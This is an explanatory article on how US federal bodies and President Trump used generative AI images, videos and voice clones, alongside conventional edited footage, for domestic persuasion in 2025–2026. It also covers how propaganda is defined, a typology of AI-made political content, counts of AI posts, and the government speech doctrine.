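# How governments use generative AI to persuade their own citizens

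## What government persuasion with generative AI means

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video from a written request or an example. Government persuasion with generative AI means that public bodies use this software to win their own population over to a policy, a belief or a way of behaving. Synthetic media are images, sound or video made wholly or partly with such software. Governments pursued the same ends long before with posters, film and broadcasting, and much of the law on the subject dates from the time of those media. The fullest recent record comes from the United States. *Memes* (2025), by the free-expression group Index on Censorship, collects AI-made images that the White House and the departments of Homeland Security and Labor had posted on their official accounts.

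A domestic persuasion campaign is a planned set of messages a government uses to try to change what its own public believes, feels or does. A vaccination drive and a series of videos praising deportations both qualify. The definition covers true and false messages, whether or not anyone used AI to make them.

### Where information ends and propaganda begins

Public information usually means information people need from a government to act, such as a filing deadline, a storm warning, or the rules for a benefit. Advertising is any message in space or airtime that someone has bought. The message can have any content, so a government can use advertising to warn people of a storm or to praise itself.

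Propaganda is harder to define. In one sense, according to the Oxford English Dictionary, it is the organised spreading of ideas or information by someone with a stake in them, typically with a slant meant to produce a certain attitude. The Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress, found in *Public Relations and Propaganda* (2005) that this definition was of little help to Congress because it covers any organised attempt to persuade, and persuasion is part of governing. By then, Congress had for more than half a century barred agencies from unauthorised spending on "publicity or propaganda", through a clause in yearly spending laws known as the propaganda rider, without defining either word. Some scholars use the term neutrally. In *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues apply the title phrase to any use of generative AI to shape public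 opinion.

Limiting agencies to stating facts would not stop them from persuading, as the Congressional Research Service has explained. In an imaginary country of 100 million people, an official might announce that lightning kills 5,000 people a year, or that each person's chance of dying by lightning this year is one two-hundredth of one per cent. The two statements are equivalent, but the first might keep a listener indoors on a cloudy day and the second probably would not. An agency can also mislead by omission, if it announces that it has solved one problem and leaves out the dozen others it neglected.

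The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, instead distinguishes public communication from political communication by purpose. In *Redefining the role of public communication in an evolving information ecosystem* (2021), it describes public communication as informing, listening and responding to citizens "in the service of the common good", and political communication as concerning elections, partisan debate, or individual politicians and parties. The OECD concedes that the distinction is often unclear in practice. The distinction also doesn't separate informing from persuading. Campaigns for masks and distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic aimed to change behaviour, and few people object when a government urges drivers to wear seat belts.

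The definitions reflect an older disagreement about what agencies are for. When a department praises the president's programme, people who want agencies to stand apart from politics will see a misuse of its position, while those who want agencies to answer to the elected president will see the department doing its job.

In a television spot that ran in September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, President Trump promises the defeat of communism, socialism and Marxism in America. The spot carries the words "Paid for by the U.S. Government". Falconer (2026) reports in *White House defends taxpayer-funded Trump ad Democrats want pulled* that the White House called it a public service announcement because Trump was not on the ballot and the spot contained no call to action. Four Democratic legislators called it government propaganda. The two sides were applying different tests, since an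 advertisement can look like campaign material without a call to vote. Falconer does not describe the spot as AI-made.

### From a request to a finished post

Suppose a government communications office wants a picture for a recruitment drive. An officer types a description of the subject, style and mood into an image generator, which has learned from a vast number of captioned pictures how words relate to shapes and colours. A common kind of generator starts with random visual noise and removes it in steps, using the description to guide each step, until a picture remains. The officer asks for several versions, picks one, requests changes in plain language and adds a caption. The officer can also start with a real photograph and have the software change one part, such as the expression on a face, and leave the rest unchanged.

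Video generators do similar work but have to keep faces and objects consistent across many frames. Voice-cloning software builds a profile of a speaker's voice from recordings, then reads a new script in that voice. Combined with machine translation, it lets a politician address people in languages the politician does not speak. Indian campaign teams dubbed candidates' speeches this way for the 2024 election.

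For text, the office gives a language model one message and a description of each audience, and the model writes a version for each. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested how much of this work can be done on ordinary hardware. He defined eight personas by ideology, style, tone and stance, including an aggressive, sarcastic far-right speaker. Four small models wrote replies as each persona to 180 discussions from a Reddit debate forum. In each discussion, they answered the opening post and the comment that had most persuaded the post's author, producing 11,520 texts. A local model graded the texts in a separate run, without human raters. Olejnik measured whether the texts stayed in character, but not whether they changed anyone's mind, and he was studying covert influence campaigns rather than press offices.

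Generative AI reduces the time, production skill and language knowledge that political persuasion requires. A political consultant in India showed Daepp and colleagues how prompting could produce a video for a message that would once have gone out as text or a still picture. Another consultant, Ritwick Shrivastav, comes from northern India and used to depend on knowing the local language. With ChatGPT, his local staff could send him translations in broken but legible English, and he felt able to work anywhere in the country. An influencer valued ChatGPT's varied captions because they helped hide paid campaigns from fact-checkers, who had learned to spot them by their repeated wording. Realism was less important, because older editing tools could often achieve it.

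Campaigns using generative AI still paid to reach people. Indian operators paid people to post the material, and campaigns bought audiences from influencers and from content farms, which build followings to profit from them. A government with a large official account or an advertising budget already has the means to reach an audience.

### Who is speaking

Someone who sees an AI-generated video of the president may not know who made it, who paid for it or who decided to publish it. These can be different people with different legal duties.

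An agency's account and the White House account are both official channels. Agencies use theirs to speak for their programmes. The White House speaks for the president, and it has published an AI-made parody of the cartoon *Rick and Morty* featuring Trump (Euronews, *White House's AI-generated Rick and Morty parody sparks huge backlash*, 2026). Trump's personal accounts are harder to classify. He was a candidate with no public office when he posted AI images of Taylor Swift fans supporting him in August 2024, but the same accounts have belonged to a sitting president since January 2025.

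In 2024 the Supreme Court considered when an official's social media post counts as government action, in a case about a city manager who had blocked a critic from his Facebook page. It does only if the official had actual authority to speak for the state and purported to use it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lindke v. Freed and Government Officials' Use of Social Media* (2024). A label such as "personal page" weighs heavily towards private speech, while the use of government staff or resources to make a post weighs towards government action. The case concerned the blocking of users, under a statute that covers state and local officials, so it does not settle when a president's posts count as government action, though the same questions are useful there.

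Donors fund the messages of parties, campaigns and political funds, whereas agencies fund those of their contractors, sometimes through a subcontractor. In an example from before generative AI, the Department of Health and Human Services hired the firm Ketchum, which hired Home Front Communications to make Medicare videos in the form of news reports. The propaganda rider still applies to outsourced work. Protect Democracy's *Propaganda Rider Two Pager* (2026) lists material made by either an agency or its contractors when it appears to come from an independent third party.

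Public money is least involved when officials repost the work of private creators. In November 2026 Trump shared on Truth Social, his social network, an animated AI video that showed a violent, fictional White House press briefing and falsely described Michelle Obama as a man. *Trump shares animated AI video saying “Michelle Obama is a man”* (Gibbs, 2026) credits the video to a user of X and mentions no payment. Trump gave it an audience and his endorsement. A law about spending has little to regulate in a repost, which costs almost nothing however many people see it.

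The government-paid television ads of autumn 2026 show that an ad's legal position can change when someone else pays for it, even if its content stays the same, because the rider restricts public funds and leaves donors' money to other laws. The Department of Homeland Security had drawn on $20 million of public funds for the ads, although they promoted the president's general message, CBS News reported in *Trump administration ordered to cancel taxpayer-funded TV ads*. After protests, Trump announced that his super PAC, a political fund that runs on private donations, would pay from then on, according to CBS News in *Trump says his super PAC will start paying for controversial taxpayer-funded ads*. The super PAC would not repay the $11 million or more already spent, Walker (2026) wrote in *Trump's PAC won't pay taxpayers back for his ads*.

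### Obvious or hidden, promotional or derogatory

Public worry about political AI has centred on deepfakes, usually understood as convincing fakes that damage the people they show. Daepp and colleagues, writing in September 2025, investigated what people had actually been making with AI. They recorded 64 hours of interviews with 72 people around the 2024 national elections, 35 in Taiwan in the weeks before and after the vote and 37 in India just after the results. In Taiwan they sought out "defenders", such as fact-checkers, journalists, researchers and officials. In India they also interviewed creators, including influencers, political consultants and advertisers.

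They sorted the portrayals of candidates by whether the use of AI was obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal was promotional or derogatory. A label or visible mark sometimes made the AI use obvious, but more often a cartoonish or exaggerated style did.

| | AI use obvious | AI use hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Promotional** | "Soft fake": a clone of a candidate's voice sings a song | "Auth fake": a candidate authorises the dubbing of a speech into other languages |
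| **Derogatory** | "Deep roast": a filter gives users the face of an angry, scolding candidate | "Deep fake": someone alters a speech to include controversial statements |

"Hidden" in this scheme refers to the AI, whereas the American legal idea of covert propaganda concerns a hidden government role. A realistic fake posted on a department's own account hides only the use of AI, while a recognizably AI-generated cartoon that a department secretly pays an influencer to post hides only the department's role.

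The defenders had mainly expected deepfakes but saw relatively few. Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade rather than deceive, and found that they could do it openly. Shrivastav's team made one image "more cartoony" so that nobody would think it was real, and he thought it still got the message across. Creators also feared the consequences of deception, since a realistic fake could bring a defamation charge and influencers expected to lose work if clients caught them doing something shady. Indian fact-checkers even saw use of ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning service, drop when it introduced a fee of $1 a month, because payment tied users to an identity.

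In Taiwan, the larger concern was distortion, which means trying to crowd out some stories and promote others. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, compared it to a denial-of-service attack, in which a flood of requests stops a server from responding to anyone. One tool for distortion was "AIPasta", which consists of many AI-reworded copies of a single message. Readers mistake these for a real consensus more easily than they do identical copies.

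The study supports its claim about motives better for India than for Taiwan, where the team interviewed no creators. It draws on experts and insiders rather than audiences. It also covers candidates and campaigns rather than government agencies, and this limitation matters most here because fear of prosecution and of losing clients restrained the Indian creators, while a government may feel little of either. Still, Alex Mahadevan, who directs the media-literacy programme MediaWise, reached a similar judgement about the Trump administration's AI images. Index on Censorship quotes him as saying, "It's not designed to deceive the viewer."

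Official American posts from 2025 can fill all four cells, though some fit better than others. The White House's picture of Trump and Vice President Vance in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli is promotional and obvious. Homeland Security's picture of alligators wearing the caps of the immigration agency ICE, which mocks people who objected to a detention centre in Florida, is derogatory and obvious. The nearest match for the promotional and hidden cell is an AI-generated Labor Department recruitment poster with the worn look of mid-century print. A viewer could take it for old artwork, but the match is imperfect because the poster shows a generic worker, not a politician who authorised his own likeness.

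The derogatory and hidden cell is contested. In July 2025 the White House account posted an image of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman, altered with AI so that he appeared to cry over immigration raids. The caption mocked him as "Cryin' Jimmy" but did not disclose that the tears were fake. When another altered image drew criticism in January 2026, the White House called it a meme. In Fortune's *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026), David Rand of Cornell University described the use of that word as "an attempt to cast it as a joke". It is better to classify an image by what viewers could tell when they first saw it, because if the publisher's later description settled the matter, any deep fake could be relabelled a deep roast.

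## What US agencies and the White House have published

In an early American case, Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, told reporters in October 2023 that the city had been making automated phone calls in a cloned version of his voice, in languages he does not speak, such as Mandarin and Yiddish. The calls promoted city hiring events and did not disclose that software had produced the speech. Adams said people kept stopping him in the street to say they hadn't known he spoke Mandarin. Because he had authorised the use of his voice, the calls fit the promotional and hidden category better than the Labor Department's poster does.

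The federal record since January 2025 is much longer. It deals mostly with the president, immigration and war, and it mixes AI-made posts with others that staff filmed or cut together from old clips. The White House and agencies rarely make clear which posts are AI-made. In July 2025 the White House posted a video of a golden White House and mocked "haters" who say it's AI, according to Tuquero (2025), who reviewed the administration's AI posts for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Journalists or fact-checkers usually identify the AI-made posts, and in some cases the use of AI is suspected but unconfirmed.

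### White House images in 2025

On 19 February 2025 Trump likened himself to a king in a Truth Social post about New York's congestion charge. Less than an hour later, according to PBS News' *Trump's team keeps posting AI portraits of him and we keep clicking*, the White House account on X published an AI-made picture of him in a crown. The picture imitated a *Time* magazine cover, with the headline "Long Live The King". The apparent aim was to praise the president and, presumably, to provoke his critics.

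On 27 March the same account posted an AI-generated cartoon, in the gentle style of Studio Ghibli's films, of a Dominican woman weeping as immigration officers arrested her. The post mocked her and advertised the arrests. Michigan Public's *What's behind the Trump administration's immigration memes?* (2025) describes Homeland Security's posts from that summer as a later phase of the same approach.

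On 2 May, less than two weeks after the death of Pope Francis, Trump's personal account posted a picture of him dressed as the pope, and the White House reposted it. The picture drew 103 million views on X, the most of any White House post discussed in Fast Company's *The White House's new social media strategy* (2025). X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, so the figure includes people who saw the picture because others were condemning it. Trump said that he had nothing to do with the picture and that "Somebody did it in fun." He shrugged when a reporter pressed him about sharing it from the official account.

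Later White House images showed the president as a Jedi from *Star Wars* and as Superman. Others attacked his opponents. When Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised his financial support for Javier Milei, the president of Argentina, the White House replied with an AI image of her in tears, dressed as Eva Perón in the film *Evita*.

Trump posted some of the harshest material on his own Truth Social account. On 26 January 2025 he posted an AI image of himself in a pinstripe suit and fedora beside a sign reading "FAFO", short for a vulgar warning about consequences. Users shared it 14,600 times. A deepfake video he posted on 29 September was shared 19,400 times, the most for any AI post on the account since his return to office. It put a sombrero and moustache on Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, and had Senator Chuck Schumer say that nobody likes Democrats. Tuquero says the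 video promoted a false claim that Democrats had shut down the government to give illegal immigrants free health care. White House accounts also used the video. On 18 October Trump shared an AI video of himself in a fighter jet, dumping excrement on Americans protesting against him.

Not all of this looks planned. In September 2025 Trump posted, and later deleted, a fake Fox News segment that showed him promoting "medbeds", imaginary beds that supposedly cure diseases. When a reporter asked what he had meant to communicate, his press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said he likes to share memes and videos, including things he sees other people post. If she was right, some of the president's posts are too haphazard to count as a domestic persuasion campaign, though the agencies' posts fit that description more easily.

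### Homeland Security's immigration and recruitment posts

In June 2025 the Department of Homeland Security posted a picture of Uncle Sam nailing up a poster that urged Americans to "report all foreign invaders" and gave ICE's hotline. The department and the White House also posted it on Instagram. It was plainly meant to get people to inform on immigrants. Duffy, Lyngaas and Maruf reported in *DHS posted an image calling for help locating ‘all foreign invaders.’* that far-right accounts had circulated the picture earlier. It is not known whether the picture was made with AI.

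The department followed on 28 June with AI-made alligators in ICE caps. By August it had also released a video warning "every criminal illegal alien in America" that a special Border Patrol unit would hunt them down, though no evidence has emerged that this video was made with AI. It looks meant to deter immigrants, but Heidi Beirich, who studies extremism, thought it was also for supporters at home. She said in the article that Michigan Public carried that such videos had "a very Crusades feeling" and played on the emotions of some Christians.

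Police officials in Colorado warned internally that the Department of Homeland Security's recruitment posts for ICE contained so many white supremacist themes that they could endanger the public, according to records obtained by Sledge and Biddle (2026) for *ICE Recruitment Tweets Are So Racist*. The officials objected to the themes, which an illustrator could also have produced, so their warning does not show that the posts were made with generative AI. 404 Media's *Iran Is Winning the AI Slop Propaganda War* describes the department's pictures of young ICE agents in airports as "fashwave filtered", meaning that they have a retro look popular with the online far right. That look does not prove that the department used generative AI either.

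The White House moved from cartoons to realistic images in January 2026, when it posted an altered photograph showing the civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears after her arrest. The account of Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, had posted the original (Associated Press, 2026).

### How ICE's media team worked

The most detailed evidence of how immigration posts are made concerns filmed footage. The Washington Post's *‘It’s a war’*, published in December 2025, draws on thousands of internal messages from ICE's public affairs team and accounts from six current or former Homeland Security officials. The team had several dozen press officers, producers and strategists in Washington and the field offices. For years it had produced public service announcements and news releases that few Americans saw. In Trump's second term, new political appointees arrived with White House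 orders to put immigration first and produce dramatic pictures of arrests.

Many of the requests reached staff through Emily Covington, ICE's assistant director for public affairs, who asked for "good arrest videos" and "high profile arrests". Producers rode along with agents and alerted their supervisors when they saw something cinematic. A digital team edited the footage, hurried to post it, and ranked the posts by how many people saw and responded to them. The first video to go viral, in late May 2025, showed agents shoving men face down on the ground outside a home improvement store in Baltimore. It drew 2.1 million views in 13 hours, and the White House reposted it as an "EPIC Takedown".

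Staff chose which operations to promote based on the slogan that ICE arrested the "Worst of the Worst". If an operation did not match it, one official said, "it's going to be killed." When the people arrested had no criminal record, staff looked for something else to highlight, such as a bad immigration history. In October 2025, agents in Houston arrested more than 120 people in one night, and the team did not know whether all of them had criminal records. It chose a caption about the danger of "illegal aliens" driving. A producer suggested country music for the video, but Covington wanted something "more hard-core", and the team used a rap song without permission. The video got more than a million views.

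In May 2025, at the White House's request, Covington asked whether staff could re-edit a video of a deportation flight to show fewer women, and an official replied that a producer would cut them. Even if every remaining shot were genuine, such an edit would give viewers a wrong idea of who was on the plane.

On 10 June, during protests in Los Angeles against mass deportation, an ICE official told colleagues that the White House wanted them to start "flooding the airwaves" with that day's arrests across the country, on social media and in the press. Laszlo Baksay, Covington's deputy, asked whether they had enough material to post every 30 minutes until midnight. They had a backlog because they had paused their posts for two days. One official proposed making the material last by having local offices post it first and headquarters repost it. ICE's X account, which had posted three times earlier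 that day, then posted 38 times in 11 hours, about once every 17 minutes.

Tricia McLaughlin, the department's spokeswoman, told the Post that the White House had given its communications staff "autonomy to create content". Her claim may be true of captions and music, but it is harder to reconcile with requests about how often to post, which city to feature and which passengers to leave out.

By late June one official complained that the department kept "wanting more and more" from a very small staff, and press officers were filming raids on their phones. Generative AI would be an obvious way to ease the workload, though the Post does not mention it. The department uses video generators from Google and Adobe for public material, according to Particle News' *DHS Confirms AI Video Use as White House Post Highlights Gaps*, a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

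### Videos about the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Within days, the White House and the Pentagon were publishing videos on X, TikTok and Instagram that mixed military footage with clips from games, films and sport. Stoddart (2026), in *White House posts so-called 'hype' videos combining real Iran war footage*, noted that the word "wasted", which *Grand Theft Auto* players see when their character dies, appeared over images of explosions.

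These videos concentrated on how the country was fighting, whereas past administrations often used publicity early in a war to explain why, according to Interaksyon's *SpongeBob, Iron Man and Call of Duty* (2026), a Reuters report. Kristopher Purcell, who worked in White House communications before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, thought the videos were aimed at young men, a group with whom Trump had done well in 2024. Spokeswoman Anna Kelly said the White House would keep showing the destruction of Iran's missiles and factories.

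The Daily Wire's *The White House Hype Videos on Its War in Iran* (2026) also helps to date the posts from the first week, and Atlanta Black Star's *Trump tries to score points against a rival online* (2026) helps to date those from the second. All the videos in the table appeared on White House accounts.

| Date in 2026 | Content | Views | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | "Operation Epic Fury": bombers and explosions to a dance track, on TikTok | Over 18 million | None known |
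| Early March | A scene from *Call of Duty*, then real strikes with the game's kill scores | Over 58 million | None known |
| Early March | SpongeBob SquarePants asks "Wanna see me do it again?" between explosions | Over 9 million | None known |
| 6 March | "Touchdown": American football tackles that cut to explosions | Unknown | None known |
| 11 March | Iran's military as bowling pins | 38 million | Reported, not confirmed |
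| 12 March | "Undefeated": the war as a set of Nintendo Wii sports games | Unknown | None known |

Of the items in the table, the bowling video comes closest to being AI-made. Atlanta Black Star calls it "reportedly AI-generated" but doesn't say who identified it as such. Part of it is older material, since it opens with a 2012 broadcast of the bowler Pete Weber, according to The Daily Beast's *White House Posts Utterly Deranged Bowling Video to Hype Trump’s War*. "Undefeated" cuts between scenes from the Wii games and footage of bombs and missiles (The Nation, 2026), which an editor could do without generative AI.

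Mixing sources could also mislead. Reuters checked the TikTok video of 3 March and found that some of the aircraft shots were stock footage from before the war. Craig Silverman, a researcher of digital deception, told Reuters that this kind of work used to take time and a lot of knowledge. He said a White House social media manager could now make something good-looking in half an hour with "one of these tools", but did not say which tools he meant.

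The approach lasted beyond the opening weeks. Axios' *Trump revels in fire and might while selling the Iran war's end* (2026) reported that on 8 July, amid new strikes, Trump himself posted several videos of explosions across Iran. Kelly's defence this time was that he would "never apologize for honoring the incredible talent of our warfighters".

### Official posts from September 2026

Over the Labor Day weekend, two months before the midterm elections, Trump and the White House released an unusually large number of memes. One video showed him as a superhero who builds a border wall and a row of factories with the Green Lantern's ring. Another post showed him in a hockey uniform, looming over Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, who cowered on the ice. In *With AI memes, Trump promotes mythical version of himself*, Boak (2026) says that AI generated some of the pictures but does not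 say whether each one was AI-generated. Boak reports that Trump takes some memes from online supporters and that government staff make others as official messaging. Staff had recently produced a series of old-fashioned video games, including a version of *Tetris* called "Build the Wall".

Homeland Security was still splicing footage to make its videos. On 27 September it posted one built around Brian Dawkins, a retired American football player, and then refused the National Football League's formal request to take it down, according to Raw Story's *Trump's DHS thumbs its nose at NFL over controversial video* (2026). That week PBS News' *Homeland Security spending $20M in taxpayer funds for pro-Trump ads* (2026) reported on the department's television campaign.

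IBTimes UK's *US Goes Into 'Sh*tposting' Overdrive* (2026) collected official posts from Halloween, days before the midterms. ICE posted montages of arrests, the Pentagon posted threats involving missiles, and the White House showed a pumpkin with a sombrero carved into it. Another post featured a "SNAP FRAUDSTER" costume, a reference to the federal food aid programme. The posts seem to have been meant to mock and frighten, and none is known to be AI-made.

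Official accounts now post such strange material that a fake post can pass for a real one. In November 2026, an image of Trump as a British redcoat with the slogan "Patriots in Control" circulated, supposedly from the White House. Lead Stories' *NO Evidence White House Posted Image Showing Trump As A British Redcoat* (2026) identified the image as AI-generated and found no evidence that the White House had posted it. A screenshot is therefore weak evidence for any entry in this record, and a link to the account that posted the material is much better.

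### The president's personal posts in 2026

Some of Trump's own side objected to two posts on his account. In February it carried a racist video that showed Barack and Michelle Obama as primates, which he deleted after a backlash. On 13 April he posted an AI image of himself resembling Jesus, wearing a white robe and reaching towards a man's forehead. An administration official called it "sacrilegious at best" (Al Yafai, 2026, *Slopaganda Comes of Age*). Trump deleted that too, and said he had thought it showed him as a doctor.

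In November, Trump shared an AI cartoon of a violent press briefing, just after suggesting that Dana White, head of the martial arts company UFC, might become his press secretary. In the cartoon, White calls on fighters to attack reporters, Gibbs reports. Trump later said the suggestion had been a joke.

Two other posts that month are harder to take as jokes, because each presented a touching scene as if it had happened. On 15 November Trump posted a video of American soldiers kneeling in prayer on a runway. Willis (2026) points out in *Trump drops ‘absolutely sickening’ AI troop video* that fact-checkers had identified it as AI-generated in April, when it was on TikTok. The other post told how Trump had helped the son of Markwayne Mullin, Noem's successor as homeland security secretary, recover from a brain injury. Lead Stories' *Real AND AI-Generated Details In Trump Post About Markwayne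 Mullin's Son Jim* (2026) separates the true details from the AI-generated ones and concludes that the pictures were not real photographs. Both posts were promotional and hid their use of AI, and a sympathetic reader would have had little reason to doubt them.

On 3 December Trump reposted a video from The United Spot, an account that labels its work satire and parody. In it, an AI-generated Trump wonders whether he should have become president, and Ronald Reagan shows him how badly the country would have fared without him. *Trump Questions Becoming President in AI Video* (James, 2026) traces the plot to the film *It's a Wonderful Life*. On 6 December Trump shared a video of talking babies who salute soldiers, with the comment "So cute!!!" The video appears to be AI-generated, according to *'So cute!' Trump gushes over seemingly fake video of talking babies* (Raw Story, 2026), but that judgement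 is based on how it looks.

### How many of the posts are AI-made

Tuquero's review for PolitiFact is the closest to a systematic count of AI posts by Trump and the White House. From the inauguration in January 2025 to 23 October, 36 posts on Trump's Truth Social account used AI. Of these, 21 promoted or sensationalised Trump and his administration, 12 degraded his opponents and three supported his position on an issue. The White House account on X had at least 14 AI posts. These totals average roughly one AI post a week on Trump's account and one every three weeks on the White House account.

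PolitiFact's Tuquero does not describe how the team searched the accounts or identified AI-generated images. A search by eye will catch an obvious fake, such as Trump in a papal robe, more reliably than a lightly altered photograph. The Truth Social figure includes reposts, so it measures what the president circulated rather than what his staff produced. There is no comparable figure for Homeland Security, Labor or the Pentagon.

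*Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (Walker, Schiff and Schiff, 2024) presents a more rigorous database of political deepfakes and cruder fakes made without AI, with each item coded using descriptors from political science and related fields. But the database covers fakes from any source, so its total would not show how many appeared on government accounts. There is no known public count for all federal agencies, or for any period after October 2025.

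According to incomplete figures, ICE posted more often on X in 11 hours of one day in June than Trump's account posted AI-generated content in nine months. AI images drew much of the attention, but they may have been a small part of what the government published to persuade the public.

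## The case that this is ordinary government communication

Officials have often answered criticism of their posts with jokes. When NPR asked about the immigration posts of summer 2025, White House spokeswoman Abigail Jackson replied, "The White House consistently posts banger memes," then mocked the broadcaster, according to NPR's *What's behind the Trump administration's immigration memes?* The strongest defence combines other officials' remarks with those of a sympathetic Republican consultant and Supreme Court opinions. The Court's leading cases on government messages concern things like monuments, advertisements and licence plates, and none involves AI.

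### Explaining policy is part of governing

An elected government has to tell people what it is doing and why, and it can hardly do that without arguing for its own policies. In 1990 the Supreme Court warned that if any citizen could stop publicly paid officials from expressing a view that citizen disliked, only private speakers could debate issues of great public concern. The Court repeated the passage in *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditor that interprets spending law for Congress, also accepts that agencies may defend their policies.

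Kaelan Dorr, the White House deputy communications director, made a version of this argument about the AI-made cartoon of a weeping Dominican woman under arrest. He wrote that Americans should be upset about her earlier conviction for trafficking fentanyl, not about the cartoon. On this view, the picture drew attention to a fact that helped justify the arrest.

But many of the AI posts don't explain any policy. Most of those that PolitiFact counted on Trump's Truth Social account promoted him or his administration, and very few supported his position on an issue. A defender could reply that praising a president helps his programme because he needs to be popular to get it through, but that reasoning would justify almost any campaign advertisement at public expense. Recruitment posts are easier to defend, because Homeland Security was trying to hire about 10,000 new ICE agents and had to tell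 people about the jobs.

### The government speech doctrine

The First Amendment's Free Speech Clause limits how the government regulates private speech. Under the government speech doctrine, which the Supreme Court has developed since the 1990s, the clause does not apply when the government speaks for itself. A health department can campaign against smoking without having to pay for a campaign in favour of it.

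The doctrine grew out of *Rust v. Sullivan*, in which the Court narrowly upheld a ban on abortion counselling by health workers who received certain federal funds. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that the government had "merely chosen to fund one activity to the exclusion of the other", in a passage that the free-speech group FIRE quotes. In an encyclopedia entry for the Free Speech Center, the law professor G. Alex Sinha discusses all seven cases in the table.

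| Case | Dispute | Did the government win on this ground? |
|---|---|---|
| *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) | Ban on abortion counselling in a federally funded programme | Yes, though the opinion did not use the term "government speech" |
| *Legal Services Corp. v. Velazquez* (2001) | Ban on federally funded lawyers taking cases that sought to reform welfare law | No |
| *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005) | Compulsory payments by ranchers for beef advertising | Yes |
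| *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009) | City park with a Ten Commandments monument that refused another religion's monument | Yes |
| *Walker v. Texas Division, Sons of Confederate Veterans* (2015) | Texas's refusal of a licence plate with the Confederate battle flag | Yes |
| *Matal v. Tam* (2017) | Whether trademarks are government speech | No |
| *Shurtleff v. City of Boston* (2022) | Flags on city property that Boston regularly let civilians use for flags of their choice | No |

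The boundary between government and private speech is uncertain. The Court divided five to four in *Walker*, according to the ABA Journal, and Sinha notes that scholars have struggled to reconcile *Rust* with *Velazquez*. But a video that White House staff make and post on the White House account is an easy case, because no private speaker is involved. Someone who sued because the video took a side would almost certainly lose.

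Even then, the video could be unlawful on other grounds. In *Summum*, Justice Alito wrote that government speech must respect the ban on establishing a religion, and that laws, regulations and established practice can limit officials' advocacy. Some of Homeland Security's videos come close to these limits. One, which is not known to be AI-made, quoted the Book of Proverbs over footage of armed border agents. X disabled another after a copyright claim over a Jay-Z song.

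*Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), a case about beef advertising, is the most useful for judging propaganda. Federal law charged $1 for each head of cattle sold, and part of the money paid for advertisements with the slogan "Beef. It's What's for Dinner." Many carried a notice that "America's Beef Producers" had funded them. Some ranchers objected because the advertisements promoted all beef alike, including imports they considered inferior. Justice Scalia wrote for five justices that the advertisements were the government's own speech, since Congress had set the message and the agriculture secretary could veto every word. The ranchers therefore had no First Amendment right to withhold their money, even if viewers did not know that the government was speaking.

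Justice Souter, who dissented, agreed that governments must be free to speak and that voters are the usual check, because if enough of them disagree, "the next election will cancel the message." But he argued that voters cannot hold officials to account for an advertisement they believe came from ranchers. Justice Ginsburg, who voted for the government on other grounds, also resisted treating unattributed advertisements as government speech. Their objection has little force against a post on an official account, where anyone can see who published it, but it would have much more if an agency secretly gave an AI video to influencers.

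Elections may be a weak check even when the speaker is known. *Rethinking the Government Speech Doctrine, Post-Trump*, a law review symposium article, notes that many of Trump's statements as president were meant to influence how people governed themselves. If official messages can change votes, officials have some influence over the people who are supposed to judge them. A defender could answer that every successful explanation of a policy has this effect, and that opposition parties and the press are free to reply. Judges would also struggle to decide which truthful messages were too persuasive. This defense is weaker if the message is false, because voters who believe it have no reason to punish anyone for it.

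Members of the audience might try to sue as listeners instead. *First Amendment — Government Speech in Schools* (2026), a Harvard Law Review comment, discusses a 2025 appeals court ruling that students could not challenge a school curriculum by claiming a right to receive information. The comment describes the government speech doctrine's effect on listeners as "underdetermined", particularly where the law requires them to be present. An adult who can close an app may have an even weaker claim than those students. But the students objected to missing information, and the ruling leaves open whether a citizen could challenge a deliberate fake.

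The freedom to persuade also does not include coercion. In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), a unanimous Court held that officials may criticise beliefs in the hope of persuading others but may not use their power to punish or suppress speech. The gun-rights group said that New York's financial regulator had used its power this way in meetings with executives and guidance letters to insurers, according to JURIST's *SCOTUS unanimously backs NRA on First Amendment ruling* (2024). A mocking meme about a critic would normally count as persuasion, but a threat to investigate the critic's employer could be coercion.

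### Posters, films and paid advertising

Governments promoted themselves with images long before they had computers. Alito observed in *Summum* that rulers have put up statues of themselves since ancient times to remind their subjects of their power. In 1917 the US Army recruited soldiers with a poster of Uncle Sam pointing at the viewer, and during the Second World War it commissioned the Hollywood director Frank Capra to make films explaining why the country was fighting. Homeland Security's recruitment posts copy the look of wartime posters. When critics linked one captioned "Which way, American man?" to a white nationalist book, spokeswoman Tricia McLaughlin replied that it merely showed Uncle Sam "at a crossroads".

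Large advertising budgets aren't new either. The beef programme spent more than $29 million on promotion within the United States in fiscal year 2000, compared with the $20 million that Homeland Security set aside for its television campaign in 2026. The White House called criticism of the 2026 advertisements "highly dishonest" in a statement quoted in Raw Story's *White House lashes out over ‘highly dishonest’ attacks on controversial Trump ad* (2026). It also compared them with advertisements that earlier administrations paid for, according to *Experts Question the White House's Defense of Taxpayer-Funded Ads* (Gore, Farley and Robertson, 2026). The 2026 advertisements are not known to be AI-made, but the comparison would still apply if they were.

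These precedents show that governments may advertise, but not that every government advertisement is proper. Legal experts said the Trump advertisements differed from earlier announcements because they did not help people use any specific programme, according to Scripps News' *Taxpayers have funded nearly $1.5M in pro-Trump ads* (2026). ABC News' *White House airs more taxpayer-funded ads promoting Trump* (2026) found that one of the advertisements had already appeared in a Trump campaign advertisement in 2023. Seat-belt campaigns don't offer anyone a benefit to claim either, but they ask viewers to do something for their own safety, whereas an advertisement that works equally well for a candidate is hard to distinguish from campaigning. In October 2026 a federal judge found that the advertisements had probably broken the ban on propaganda spending, according to Law360's *DC Judge Finds Trump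 Ads Likely Broke Propaganda Ban*. She later declined to extend her order because the midterms had passed.

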